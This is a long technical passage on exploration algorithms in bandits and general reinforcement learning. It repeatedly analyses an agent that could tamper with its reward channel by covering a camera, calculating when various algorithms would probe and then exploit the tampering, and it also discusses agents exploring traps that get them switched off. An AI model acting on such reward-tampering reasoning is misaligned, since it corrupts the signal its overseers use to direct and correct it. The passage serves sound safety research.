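The revealing action mentioned earlier shows how much reward a rule can lose by ignoring neutral probes. It never gives the highest reward, but it identifies the action that does. Russo and Van Roy number it 0 and the other actions from 1 to *K*. One of the others gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the best. If action θ is best, action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ), so a reward of 1/2 means that action 1 is best, 1/4 means action 2, and 1/6 means action 3.

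Thompson sampling never takes action 0 and tries the others one at a time. An upper-confidence-bound rule, the usual form of optimism, does the same, because the highest plausible reward is 1 for every untried action and at most 0.5 for action 0. With *K* = 100, both rules need 50.5 rounds on average to find the action that has reward 1, and lose 49.5 in reward before they find it. Information-directed sampling takes action 0 in the first round and the best action from then on. It loses about 0.97 in total, and the loss stays below 1 however large *K* is.

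A greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest expected reward in the current round, would also choose action 0. With *K* = 100, that action's expected reward is 0.026, compared with 0.01 for each of the others. So Thompson sampling and optimism can miss an action that a much simpler rule would choose. In the camera case, though, a greedy agent would not choose the probe, because it yields less reward than working.

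In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, the problem amounts to finding the one live switch among 1,024. The agent can press any set of switches together, and if the live one is among them, its reward is 1 divided by the number pressed. Pressing only the live switch gives the highest reward, so Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules always press one switch at a time and may need about a thousand rounds. Information-directed sampling presses half of the remaining candidates each time and finds the live switch in ten rounds.

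### What information-directed sampling guarantees

Written as a formula, the ratio that information-directed sampling minimises in each round is

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / *g*(π).

Here π gives the probability that the agent takes each action, Δ(π) is the expected regret and *g*(π) is the information gain about the best action. The agent can always achieve the minimum by mixing at most two actions, as it did with working and probing in the worked example.

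Russo and Van Roy also explain why the rule has to randomise. Suppose one action is known to give a reward of 1 half the time, while another gives a reward of 1 either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. An agent that always makes the same choice when it has the same beliefs may choose the known action. It then learns nothing, so its beliefs and choice never change. If it instead takes the uncertain action whatever its beliefs, it will keep doing so even after learning that the action is worse. For the same reason, if an agent with a camera learns nothing from ordinary work, any rule that depends only on its current beliefs and doesn't randomise will lead it to test its reward channel immediately or never.

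Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected regret of any rule over *T* rounds is at most

√(Ψ̄ × *H* × *T*),

where Ψ̄ is the rule's average ratio and *H* is the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best. For information-directed sampling, the ratio is never more than half the number of actions. Total regret therefore grows no faster than the square root of *T*, and the average loss per round falls towards zero.

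Thompson sampling has the same worst-case limit on its ratio, so this guarantee doesn't distinguish the two rules. Their ratios can still differ greatly on a particular problem. In the first round of the switch example, the ratio is about 129 for Thompson sampling and about 1.4 for information-directed sampling, with information measured in natural logarithms.

The regret that the guarantee limits is also an average over the agent's own prior. If the agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.001, its regret when that hypothesis is true can be up to a thousand times the limit. An agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still take a very long time to test a true signal hypothesis that it considered improbable.

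### A poor arm that provides the most information

The revealing action is a contrived case, as Russo and Van Roy admit. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found a similar failure in one of the simplest extensions of the slot-machine problem. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the numbers but not the weights, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their example has three arms:

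*x*₁ = (1, 0), *x*₂ = (0, 1), *x*₃ = (1 − ε, 8αε).

Here ε is a small number and α determines how wide a range of weights the agent treats as plausible. The true weights are 1 and 0, so the average rewards of arms 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 1 − ε. Arm 1 is the best, and arm 3 is almost as good.

The agent soon learns the first weight, because it plays arm 1 most of the time. To be sure that arm 1 is best, it also has to check that the second weight is not above 1/(8α), since arm 3 would then be better. Arm 2's reward is the second weight plus noise, so playing it measures the weight directly. Arm 3's reward contains the same weight multiplied by 8αε, which makes the weight much harder to distinguish from the noise.

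With α = 1 and ε = 0.001, an agent that will play *n* rounds needs about 128 log *n* plays of arm 2 to rule out arm 3. Each play loses 1, so the total loss is about 128 log *n*. Playing arm 3 instead would take about 2,000,000 log *n* plays at a loss of 0.001 each, for a total loss of about 2,000 log *n*. Arm 2 has the lower reward, but each play is informative enough that the agent loses less overall by learning from it.

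An optimistic agent plays arm 2 at first, while that arm could still be the best. After about 4 log *n* plays, the highest plausible average for arm 2 falls below 1, while arm 1 still has a plausible average of at least 1. The agent then stops playing arm 2 with about one thirty-second of the evidence it needs, and has to get the rest from arm 3. Its loss is at least about 1,940 log *n*, 15 times the best achievable. The best achievable loss doesn't depend on ε, so making ε ten times smaller makes this ratio about ten times larger, and the long-run ratio has no upper limit.

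Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this for optimistic rules that use standard confidence regions, and sketch the argument for Thompson sampling. Once the agent has played arm 2 on the order of α log *n* times, it almost never draws weights that make arm 2 better than arm 1, so it also stops too early.

Both rules remain close to optimal in the worst case, meaning on whichever weights are hardest for the number of rounds available. The example shows why this is compatible with the 15-fold gap. Over a million rounds, an agent that mistook arm 3 for the best arm would lose at most 1,000. The ideal amount of exploration with arm 2 would lose roughly 1,770, so neglecting it does no harm yet. The gap appears only after tens of millions of rounds, so the flaw would matter only for an agent that makes very many decisions.

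The claim that agents following these rules never run neutral probes also needs qualifying, because they avoid an action only once they are confident that it isn't the best. In the worked example, the agent knows from the start that the probe gives a reward of 0.55. An agent that had never shown a card to a camera might try it a few times to see what reward it gives, and learn something about its reward channel by accident.

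### Environments with no second chances

Unlike a slot-machine player, who can always go back to an earlier choice, an agent in the world may change its surroundings permanently. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent with a countable list of possible environments, which may include every environment a computer could simulate. They assume that the true environment is on the list, but not that the agent can undo its mistakes or observe everything that matters.

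An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best achievable discounted reward and the reward it can expect from its own policy shrinks to zero. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, not from its first step, so an agent that has already destroyed everything of value still counts as optimal if nothing it could do now would be better.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling closes this gap on average, whichever environment on the list is the true one. Their agent follows each draw for one "effective horizon", the number of steps that account for nearly all the weight of future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first 459 steps account for 99% of the weight. The required share rises towards 100% over time, so the agent follows later draws for longer.

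The proof works because evidence can't drive the probability of the true environment to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If it draws a false hypothesis that predicts another policy would do better, it tries that policy and finds that the prediction was wrong. The remaining hypotheses correctly predict what happens under the agent's actual policy.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is asymptotically optimal across all computable environments, even if the gap between its performance and optimal performance only has to vanish on average over time. This is because the agent may at some point correctly judge that exploring is no longer worth the reward it would lose.

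*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores early. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the action again, even if the reward would have changed to 1 at step 200.

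Tampering could be like this if it became possible only after people stopped watching the camera. A Bayes-optimal agent that had failed to tamper several times might never try again. A Thompson sampler would keep trying, though less and less often, because it could always draw a hypothesis in which tampering had just become possible.

Persistent exploration can be a disadvantage. Leike and colleagues describe an agent with one arm that gives a reward of 1 − ε and *n* others, one of which gives 1 while the rest give 0. If ε is small enough given the discount rate, the Bayes-optimal policy is to play the first arm forever. With *n* = 100 and ε = 0.05, this policy loses 5 units of reward over a hundred rounds compared with always playing the best arm, while Thompson sampling loses about 50 searching for that arm.

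### Committing to a hypothesis

An agent that redraws its hypothesis at every step rarely finishes a long test, like the agent in the corridor that kept changing direction. Suppose a tampering test takes three steps, only the last of which provides evidence, and the agent abandons it whenever it draws the world-state hypothesis. If the signal hypothesis has probability 0.05 and the agent redraws at every step, it finishes a given attempt with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If it commits to each draw for three steps, the probability is 1 in 20.

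The committed agent takes 60 steps on average to finish its first test, while the agent that redraws at every step takes about 8,420. If the test took ten steps, an agent without commitment would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of finishing it on each attempt. Frequent redrawing is therefore an accidental safeguard against long tampering tests, but it also disrupts every other project that takes several steps, so designers of capable agents have good reason to avoid it.

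Leike and colleagues prove that commitment is enough for asymptotic optimality, not that it is necessary. The agent that redraws at every step would still finish the three-step test eventually. In one of their examples, commitment also causes repeated losses. A two-step detour is worthwhile only if a hidden path has opened. An agent that knew the path was closed would turn back after the first step, but the committed agent carries on and loses a fixed amount each time it checks. It never stops making this mistake, so it never settles into acting optimally at every step, although its average shortfall goes to zero. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step could remove this flaw, given strong assumptions about discounting.

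An optimistic agent can commit to finishing a test without a special rule that makes it do so. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which predicts every outcome with certainty. The agent chooses the hypothesis that allows the highest reward, follows the best policy for it, and drops it only if an observation contradicts it. They prove that the chosen hypothesis remains the most optimistic one until it is contradicted, so the agent finishes any test it starts. They also prove a limit on the number of steps in which the agent does badly. With two hypotheses and a discount factor of 0.99, it falls short of the best achievable total by more than 1, out of a possible 100, in at most about 920 steps.

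When outcomes are random, Sunehag and Hutter's agent drops a hypothesis if the probability that hypothesis gave to the data falls below a fixed fraction of the probability given by the best-fitting one. Ordinary rewards never count against the signal hypothesis, so the agent keeps it. Because the hypothesis predicts higher reward from tampering, the agent tampers at the first opportunity. A low prior probability would not prevent this, since the rule for dropping hypotheses ignores priors, so designers would have to leave the hypothesis off the list.

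### Why the best policy doesn't require neutral probes

Thompson sampling learns to act optimally even though it ignores some of the most informative actions. The guarantee requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible, so the agent needs to check only the hypotheses that predict a better policy than its current one, and it can check them by following that policy. Skipping a neutral probe slows learning but doesn't change how well the agent eventually performs. In the revealing-action example, Thompson sampling loses about 50 and then plays perfectly forever. In the linear bandit, its loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the loss per round goes to zero.

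Thompson sampling gives up knowledge that would not raise its reward. Leike and colleagues note that it explores only along policies that are optimal for some hypothesis, so it may never learn to predict what other actions would do. They contrast it with BayesExp, which explores in bursts, choosing actions for their expected information gain, and does learn such predictions. *Exploration Potential* (2016) makes the distinction precise with a measure of exploration that, unlike information gain, takes rewards into account. The measure gives a necessary and sufficient condition for asymptotic optimality.

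The agent's list of hypotheses also determines which probes are neutral. Leike and colleagues point out that the list may contain the agent's overall mixture of beliefs as a single hypothesis. In the worked example, this hypothesis would give the signal a 5% chance of being what matters. The best policy for the mixture is the Bayes-optimal plan, which includes the neutral probe if enough rounds remain. A Thompson sampler with this hypothesis on its list would run the probe whenever it drew the mixture. Designers could set the mixture's probability as close to 1 as they liked, and because evidence never changes that probability, the agent would behave like a planner almost all the time.

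Asymptotic optimality is a problem for the agent with the camera. Suppose that the signal hypothesis is on its list and correctly describes its reward, and that covering the camera remains possible and yields more reward than anything else. An agent whose shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero must then end up covering the camera nearly all the time, whether or not it first ran a neutral probe. With Thompson sampling, a low prior probability for the signal hypothesis delays this but can't prevent it unless that probability is exactly zero.

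The proofs leave open two ways to prevent or delay tampering. One is to remove the opportunity, since an agent that can no longer tamper is optimal if it does the best it can without tampering. The other is to rely on a long delay. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence, so the theorem would hold even if the agent took a million years to start tampering. The proofs therefore rule out a low prior as a permanent safeguard, but they don't establish whether the delay would be long enough to be useful.

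### Agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues conclude more broadly that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment repeats every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often, as long as the circumstances for it keep recurring. Suppose the agent has tried an action 99 times without success. One possible environment behaves exactly like the true one until the hundredth try, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience rules this out. If the agent never tried a hundredth time, it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment, so it has to try again.

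No action is a neutral probe for an agent with such a long list of hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, for example, showing the camera a card with 0.2 on it for the hundredth time will bring a reward of 1 forever. A Thompson sampler that draws this hypothesis will show the card, but the hypothesis is so improbable that the wait could be enormous. With a short list, the agent may never run the probe.

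From this result, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal in the strongest sense, any event will either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. Their title refers to one such event, the agent's destruction. An agent that tries everything will eventually destroy itself, unless it first loses the ability to do so, which they call being incapacitated. As an illustration, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

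The theorem assumes that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. Perfect and permanent control of the camera would be such a course, so an agent that achieved it might have no further reason to try new things. Before that point, the agent may run tests that get it switched off. Thompson sampling's total regret is also guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but only in environments where early mistakes matter less and less over time, which is not true of being switched off permanently. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all traps because "they might contain hidden treasure".

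Sunehag and Hutter (2015) consider a partial remedy in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first rules out every action that would be disastrous under any of its hypotheses, then chooses optimistically among the rest. This could stop a tampering test that might get the agent switched off, but not one that is safe under every hypothesis. The method also fails if each available action is disastrous under some hypothesis, because that leaves the agent no action to choose.

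Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it wants to explore. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over goes to zero. The rest of the time, Mentee chooses whatever maximises its expected long-run reward, including the benefit of what it will learn. If a reward-channel test were worthwhile on those terms, as it is for the planner in the worked example, Mentee would run the test itself as part of its ordinary planning, so relying on the mentor to explore safely wouldn't prevent it.

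### Agents that seek only knowledge

Information gain gives an agent a reason to run neutral probes, but it matters whether the agent also wants reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau) defines an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as fully as possible. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that early versions of this agent sought unpredictable observations, so random noise could distract them. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces that goal with expected information gain and proves that the new agent ignores noise, learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and avoids traps it could never leave.

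Such an agent would run either reward-channel test, but it would have no reason to keep the camera covered afterwards, because a camera that always reads 1 provides no information. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Orseau said the reason is that an agent can't fake knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, as it can with reward. Ring and Orseau had reached the same conclusion when they compared knowledge-seeking and reward-seeking agents that could alter their own inputs.

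That protection disappears when information gain serves only as a way to find reward. BayesExp explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. However unlikely the signal hypothesis is, the threshold will eventually fall below the information the agent expects from a decisive test, and the agent will investigate. Inq, introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), has no threshold but explores more often the more it expects to learn. Both agents go back to maximising reward after exploring. Either might begin with a harmless probe, but it would then use the result to cover the camera.

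## Proofs about approximate beliefs

An agent with an approximate posterior may test its reward channel sooner or later than it would with exact beliefs, test it repeatedly, or never test it. The direction of the error matters more than its size. Approximations that drop unlikely hypotheses tend to prevent the test, while those that spread probability too widely tend to bring it forward. The published proofs mostly concern Thompson sampling on slot-machine problems, so applying them to the camera requires some new arithmetic, using the payoffs from the worked example.

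### Two directions of error

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, ask whether an agent can still learn to act well if its approximation always stays within a fixed distance of the exact posterior. They measure the distance with the alpha-divergence. For an exact posterior *P* and an approximation *Q* over hypotheses *h*, this is

D(*P*, *Q*) = (1 − Σ *P*(*h*)ᵅ *Q*(*h*)¹⁻ᵅ) / (α(1 − α)).

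The value of α determines which mistakes count most. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes KL(*Q*, *P*), the average of log(*Q*/*P*) weighted by *Q*, which is the direction that variational methods usually minimise. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(*P*, *Q*), which is large when the approximation leaves out something that has positive probability under the posterior. If the posterior has two peaks and the approximation can have only one, a small α favours a narrow fit to the larger peak and a large α favours a wide fit across both.

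The worked example gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.05. Dropping that hypothesis makes KL(*Q*, *P*) equal to log(1/0.95), or about 0.051 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), while dropping the world-state hypothesis makes it log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. A variational method restricted to one of the two would therefore keep the world-state hypothesis, and the agent would never run the test.

If the approximation instead raises the probability of the signal hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.3, KL(*Q*, *P*) is 0.32 nats, about six times the divergence from dropping the hypothesis. But the Thompson sampler still tests, and its average wait falls from 20 rounds to about 3. A small divergence is therefore poor evidence that an agent will test its reward channel about as often as it would with exact beliefs.

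### Samples that are too narrow or too wide

Phan and colleagues illustrate both errors with two arms whose average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their agent starts with a misleading prior, expecting 0.1 from the better arm and 0.9 from the worse one. They compare exact Thompson sampling with two approximations, one with a posterior 4.5 times as wide and one with a posterior 0.3 times as wide. Averaged across 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, both approximations lose more reward than the exact method. The wide one returns to the worse arm too often, while the narrow one mostly stays with that arm because its samples rarely favour the better one.

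Phan and colleagues also used one method to collect the data and another to choose the actions. Exact sampling performed as well on the wide agent's data as on its own, so the wide agent was collecting enough information but using it badly. On the narrow agent's data, exact sampling did little better than the narrow agent, because the data contained too little information about the neglected arm.

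An agent that has dropped the signal hypothesis likewise collects no evidence about it. If its designers later installed a more accurate approximation, the hypothesis would return at its original probability of 0.05, and a Thompson sampler would tamper after another 20 rounds on average. A long record of ordinary work under a crude approximation therefore doesn't predict what the agent would do after the upgrade.

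### When the signal hypothesis disappears

Phan and colleagues show in their second theorem why ordinary experience may never correct the mistake. In their setup, arm 1 is better, but playing arm 2 reveals nothing about which arm is better. Their approximation gives no probability to the hypotheses that favour arm 1. The agent therefore plays arm 2 in every round, and the exact probability that arm 2 is better stays at its starting value, *z*. The error KL(*Q*, *P*) stays at log(1/*z*), and the lost reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A similar result holds for every α below 1.

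The camera example meets the theorem's condition if arm 1 is tampering and arm 2 is working. With *z* = 0.95, the error is 0.051 nats in the first round and the same after a million rounds. If the signal hypothesis had a probability of 0.001, the error from dropping it would be only 0.001 nats, so a limit on the error protects the least likely hypotheses least.

A strict enough limit would rule out this particular mistake. Phan and colleagues suspect that regret might grow more slowly once the error is below a threshold that depends on the prior, but say nobody can calculate the exact threshold for more complicated priors.

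An agent can also keep the signal hypothesis and still never act on it. If the agent averages its models and takes the action with the highest average reward, it works forever, because tampering averages 0.24 and working averages 0.6. Even with a probability of 0.3 on the signal hypothesis, tampering averages only 0.44. More generally, Oliveira (2026) notes in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* that choosing the best action according to a deterministic model provides no exploration by itself.

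Oliveira's remedy is to retrain the model in every round from a fresh random starting point, with a penalty for moving far from it. This approximates Thompson sampling. Oliveira proves that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds when the set of actions is finite, one action is uniquely best, the model can represent the truth, and favourable starting points come up often enough. The last condition matters for the camera because ordinary data fit both hypotheses equally well, so the starting point may determine which one the model learns. The share of starting points that lead to the signal hypothesis would then play the role of *w*, and if that share were zero, retraining would never produce a test.

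### When a hypothesis keeps too much probability

The first theorem of Phan and colleagues concerns the opposite error. They divide the posterior probability that arm 1 is better by a number *r* slightly above 1, and give the removed probability to arm 2. KL(*P*, *Q*) is then at most log *r*, however much evidence the agent has. An agent with an error limit of ε can therefore choose the worse arm in at least 1 − e^(−ε) of rounds forever, or about 4.9% of rounds when ε = 0.05. They prove that such an approximation exists for every α above 0.

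The same thing can happen after a reward-channel test. Suppose the designers have added a second sensor that reports the box's true number whenever a card covers the camera. The tampering test would then refute the signal hypothesis, and an agent with exact beliefs would never repeat it. If the approximation kept 5% probability on the refuted hypothesis, a Thompson sampler would go on tampering in 5% of rounds, losing 0.02 reward per round on average. This error is also 0.051 nats, but measured by KL(*P*, *Q*). KL(*Q*, *P*) is infinite because the exact posterior gives the hypothesis zero probability.

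Without the second sensor, the test would confirm the signal hypothesis and refute the world-state hypothesis. If the agent's approximate belief still gave the world-state hypothesis 5% probability after the test, the agent would cover the camera in 95% of rounds and go back to work in the other 5%.

Beliefs that are too wide don't always cause endless repetition. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, deliberately widen the distributions that Thompson sampling draws from, so that experimenters can calculate valid confidence intervals from the results. The variance of a draw for an arm is σ divided by the number of times the agent has played that arm, so the extra width shrinks with experience. Over *T* rounds, an arm whose average reward is Δ below the best gets about

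2σ log(*T*/σ) / Δ²

plays, provided that σ grows slowly with *T*. For a gap of 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 390 plays with σ = 4 and 115 with σ = 1.

The wide approximation in the simulation by Phan and colleagues also narrows as data accumulate, so in a much longer run the agent would probably settle on the better arm. This is consistent with their theorem, which shows only that a bound on the divergence doesn't guarantee that outcome. The agent with a camera gets no data about tampering while it works, so its beliefs about tampering stay too wide until the first test and narrow afterwards. Excess width of this kind makes the agent run its first test sooner but causes few repeats.

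### Limiting both errors

*Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) studies a form of optimism that scores each action by a high quantile of its believed reward. In round *t*, the original rule uses the value that the agent thinks the reward has a 1/*t* chance of exceeding. Huang and colleagues use a chance of roughly 1/√*t* instead, because extreme quantiles are more sensitive to errors in the agent's approximate beliefs.

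For arms that pay either 0 or 1, they prove that the modified rule's regret grows about as fast as √*T* if both KL(*P*, *Q*) and KL(*Q*, *P*) stay below a fixed limit for every arm. The limit can be large, since it affects only the constant in front of √*T*. They also construct approximations showing that if only KL(*P*, *Q*) is limited, regret can grow in proportion to *T* for Thompson sampling and both versions of the quantile rule, however small the limit. In their simulations with milder errors, the modified rule lost less reward than either alternative, though they averaged over only ten runs.

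Under these rules, the agent in the camera example tampers after a delay, whereas with the optimism described earlier it tampers in the first round or never. The quantile for tampering is 0.2 at first and jumps to 1 once the permitted chance falls below 0.05. The agent therefore tampers in round 21 under the original rule and in round 401 under the modified one. More generally, it waits about 1/*w* rounds under the original rule and about 1/*w*² under the modified one, so if the probability *w* were 0.001, it would wait about a million rounds under the modified rule.

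If the approximation raises *w* to 0.3, the agent tampers in round 4 under the original rule and in round 12 under the modified one. If the approximation keeps 5% probability on the signal hypothesis after a test has refuted it, the result is much worse than under Thompson sampling, because the quantile for tampering stays at 1 and the agent tampers in every round from round 21 under the original rule, or from round 401 under the modified one. Huang and colleagues' counterexample for quantile rules works the same way, by giving the worse arm too much probability of a high reward.

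A limit on KL(*P*, *Q*) stops an approximation from giving the signal hypothesis zero probability, but it still allows very small probabilities. If the exact probability is 0.05, a limit of 0.1 nats allows the approximation to go as low as 0.0027, at which a Thompson sampler waits about 370 rounds on average before testing. A limit of 0.5 nats allows a probability below one in a million, so the agent would still test eventually, but perhaps only after a million rounds.

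### How many models an ensemble needs

Ten independent draws from the posterior have a 60% chance of missing a hypothesis with probability 0.05, and sixty draws reduce that chance to about 5%. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis with probability 0.001 would take about 3,000 draws to reach the same level.

When exactly one of ten members represents the signal hypothesis, the agent acts on it in a tenth of rounds, twice as often as with exact beliefs. Across many such agents, the average probability of tampering per round is still 5%, but fewer agents account for those rounds. Within 20 rounds, 36% of agents would have tampered at least once, compared with 64% of exact Thompson samplers. Within 100 rounds, the figures are 40% and 99.4%. The test becomes less likely because the agent keeps the same members from round to round.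 Drawing ten new members in every round would remove the difference, since picking one of ten fresh draws is the same as drawing once.

Mathematicians have studied persistent ensembles most thoroughly in linear bandits like the earlier three-arm example, but with *d* weights to learn instead of two. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that an agent can fail to learn if its ensemble is too small. If the ensemble has at most *d*/2 members and the agent can choose any action of length at most 1, then for some true weights there is at least a 50% chance that the agent loses an average of at least a quarter of a unit per round, forever.

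An ensemble can fail because the agent only tries actions in the space that the members' starting vectors span. Each member starts as a random vector, and the agent chooses the action that points in the same direction as one member. The rewards then adjust the members only along directions the agent has already tried. With 5 members in 10 dimensions, for example, every action stays inside a five-dimensional space, however long the agent learns. If the best action points largely outside that space, the agent never tries it and so never collects the data that would reveal it. An ensemble without the signal hypothesis fails in a similar way, because its members all recommend work, and work produces no evidence for that hypothesis.

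Larger ensembles avoid this failure. Janz and colleagues prove that a number of members proportional to *d* log *T* is enough to match the known guarantee for Thompson sampling over *T* rounds in *d* dimensions. But the constant in their proof is so large that 10 dimensions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01 (the guarantee then holds with probability at least 96%) require about 276,000 members. An ensemble of practical size could still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

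The proof also depends on deliberately widening the spread of the members. With high probability, at least a tenth of them are optimistic about any given direction throughout the run. If this held for tampering, at least a tenth of an agent's members would overestimate the reward from tampering, even if the exact posterior gave it a much smaller chance of being best. Designers who followed this theory would therefore make the first test more likely than it is under exact Thompson sampling.

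In *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, Hwang and Oh (2026) reduce the required ensemble size by redrawing the random part of every member from time to time. The number of members needed is then proportional to *d* log *d* + *d* log log *T*. For 20 dimensions and a million rounds, this is about 112, compared with 276 for *d* log *T*, ignoring constants.

The algorithm redraws when the amount of data in some direction, including a fixed starting amount, has roughly doubled. Ordinary work can trigger a redraw even though it provides no evidence about tampering. With the smallest starting amount that the theorem allows, an agent that only worked would redraw after about 80, 240 and 560 rounds. If an ensemble of ten posterior draws followed this schedule, the initial ensemble and three redraws would give it four chances to include the signal hypothesis. The probability of never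 having included it would fall from 60% after the first chance to 13% after the fourth. Refreshing an ensemble to improve its ordinary performance could therefore restore a hypothesis that had been absent for hundreds of rounds.

### Random walks between two explanations

Most proofs that Langevin methods work well for Thompson sampling assume a log-concave posterior, which rules out more than one peak. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, prove under such an assumption that one small update per reward is enough for regret to grow at close to the best possible rate of √(*KT*), for *K* arms and *T* rounds. Their method keeps a single running estimate for each arm and adds random noise when choosing an action. If an arm's reward is probably 0.2 but possibly 1, the method can only represent this as one estimate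 somewhere in that range with noise around it.

Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, extend the guarantees to posteriors that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. This condition limits how hard it is for a random walk to move around the distribution, and some distributions with several peaks satisfy it. The amount of computation in their guarantee grows as the inverse square of a constant in the inequality.

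The constant can be tiny if the distribution has a deep valley between two peaks. Jorge and colleagues cite a result showing that lowering the probability in part of a well-behaved distribution by a factor of about 150 can shrink the constant by a factor of up to 22,000. The computation needed for the guarantee could then rise by a factor of almost 500 million. This is a worst-case figure, and an actual walk might cross the valley much sooner.

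Whether the agent with a camera faces such a valley depends on how its models represent reward. Suppose each model predicts a weighted average of the box's number and the camera's reading, and learning adjusts the weight. On ordinary days the two numbers are equal, so every weight fits the data perfectly. The posterior then has a flat ridge between the hypotheses instead of a valley, and a random walk can move from one to the other.

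If the models in between fit ordinary data badly, each new reward deepens the valley, and the walk's expected crossing time could grow exponentially with the amount of data. An agent that started on the world-state hypothesis would become less likely to reach the signal hypothesis the longer it worked, even though its exact posterior still gave that hypothesis 5%. The strongest guarantees from Jorge and colleagues also assume that the constant grows in proportion to the data, which roughly means that the whole posterior keeps tightening. Ordinary work doesn't tighten the whole posterior in either case, because it never helps distinguish box from camera.

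### Forced random actions

Phan and colleagues prove that occasional random actions can make up for an approximation that causes too little exploration. In round *t*, their agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability *p*, and otherwise samples from its approximation. *p* falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often, as it does when *p* = 1/*t*. When α is 0 or below, average regret per round then falls to zero, however large the fixed error limit is.

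The random actions provide the missing evidence, so the exact posterior concentrates on the best arm. The approximation must then favour that arm too, because otherwise KL(*Q*, *P*) would grow without limit. This isn't guaranteed for α above 0, because the approximation may keep some probability on a refuted hypothesis however much evidence arrives. In simulations, random actions reduced the regret of the narrow approximation, of small ensembles and of a variational method with 50 arms, but didn't help the wide approximation.

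With *p* = 1/*t* and the three actions of the worked example, an agent that had dropped the signal hypothesis would have a 98% chance of running one of the two tests within 100 rounds. The tampering test and the neutral probe would be equally likely to come first, so random actions also give a Thompson sampler a way to run a neutral probe. Either test would lead the agent to cover the camera in nearly every later round, so a repair that improves learning would here cause the behaviour that the designers wanted to avoid.

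This assumes that the agent recalculates its approximation from the exact posterior, as in the proofs. An agent that discarded the exact posterior and updated only its approximation would start from a probability of zero for the signal hypothesis. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, and the test's result would be impossible under the one hypothesis left. The agent's behavior would then depend on how its software handled that contradiction.

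Extending the repair to ensembles is less certain. Phan and colleagues rely on an error bound from Lu and Van Roy's original 2017 paper on ensemble sampling, and Janz and colleagues report that the proof of that paper's main regret guarantee is incorrect. The flaw may not affect the error bound, but the repair needs a sound proof of that bound.

Many algorithms also force some exploration at the start. The method of Wang and colleagues starts by playing each arm once. In some simulations, its regret grew almost linearly with time when this warm-up was too short. Yan and Zhong also assume one initial play of each arm. If tampering were one of the available actions, either method would run the tampering test within the first three rounds of the worked example, whatever the agent believed about its reward channel.

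These results treat the whole test as one action, but a real test may require several steps. Suppose the agent has ten possible actions at each step, chooses at random 10% of the time, and otherwise returns to work and loses its progress. At each step, it then has a 1% chance of randomly choosing the action the test needs next. The chance of completing a particular sequence from a given starting point is 1 in 10,000 for two steps, 1 in a million for three, and 1 in 10²⁰ for ten.

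If the random actions become rarer at the rate 1/*t*, the repair fails even for two steps. The probability of taking the right random action at step *t* and again at step *t* + 1 is

1/(10*t*) × 1/(10(*t* + 1)).

This sums to 0.01 over all future steps, so the agent has at least a 99% chance of never completing the sequence by random actions. A schedule that guarantees infinitely many one-step tests may therefore never produce a two-step test.

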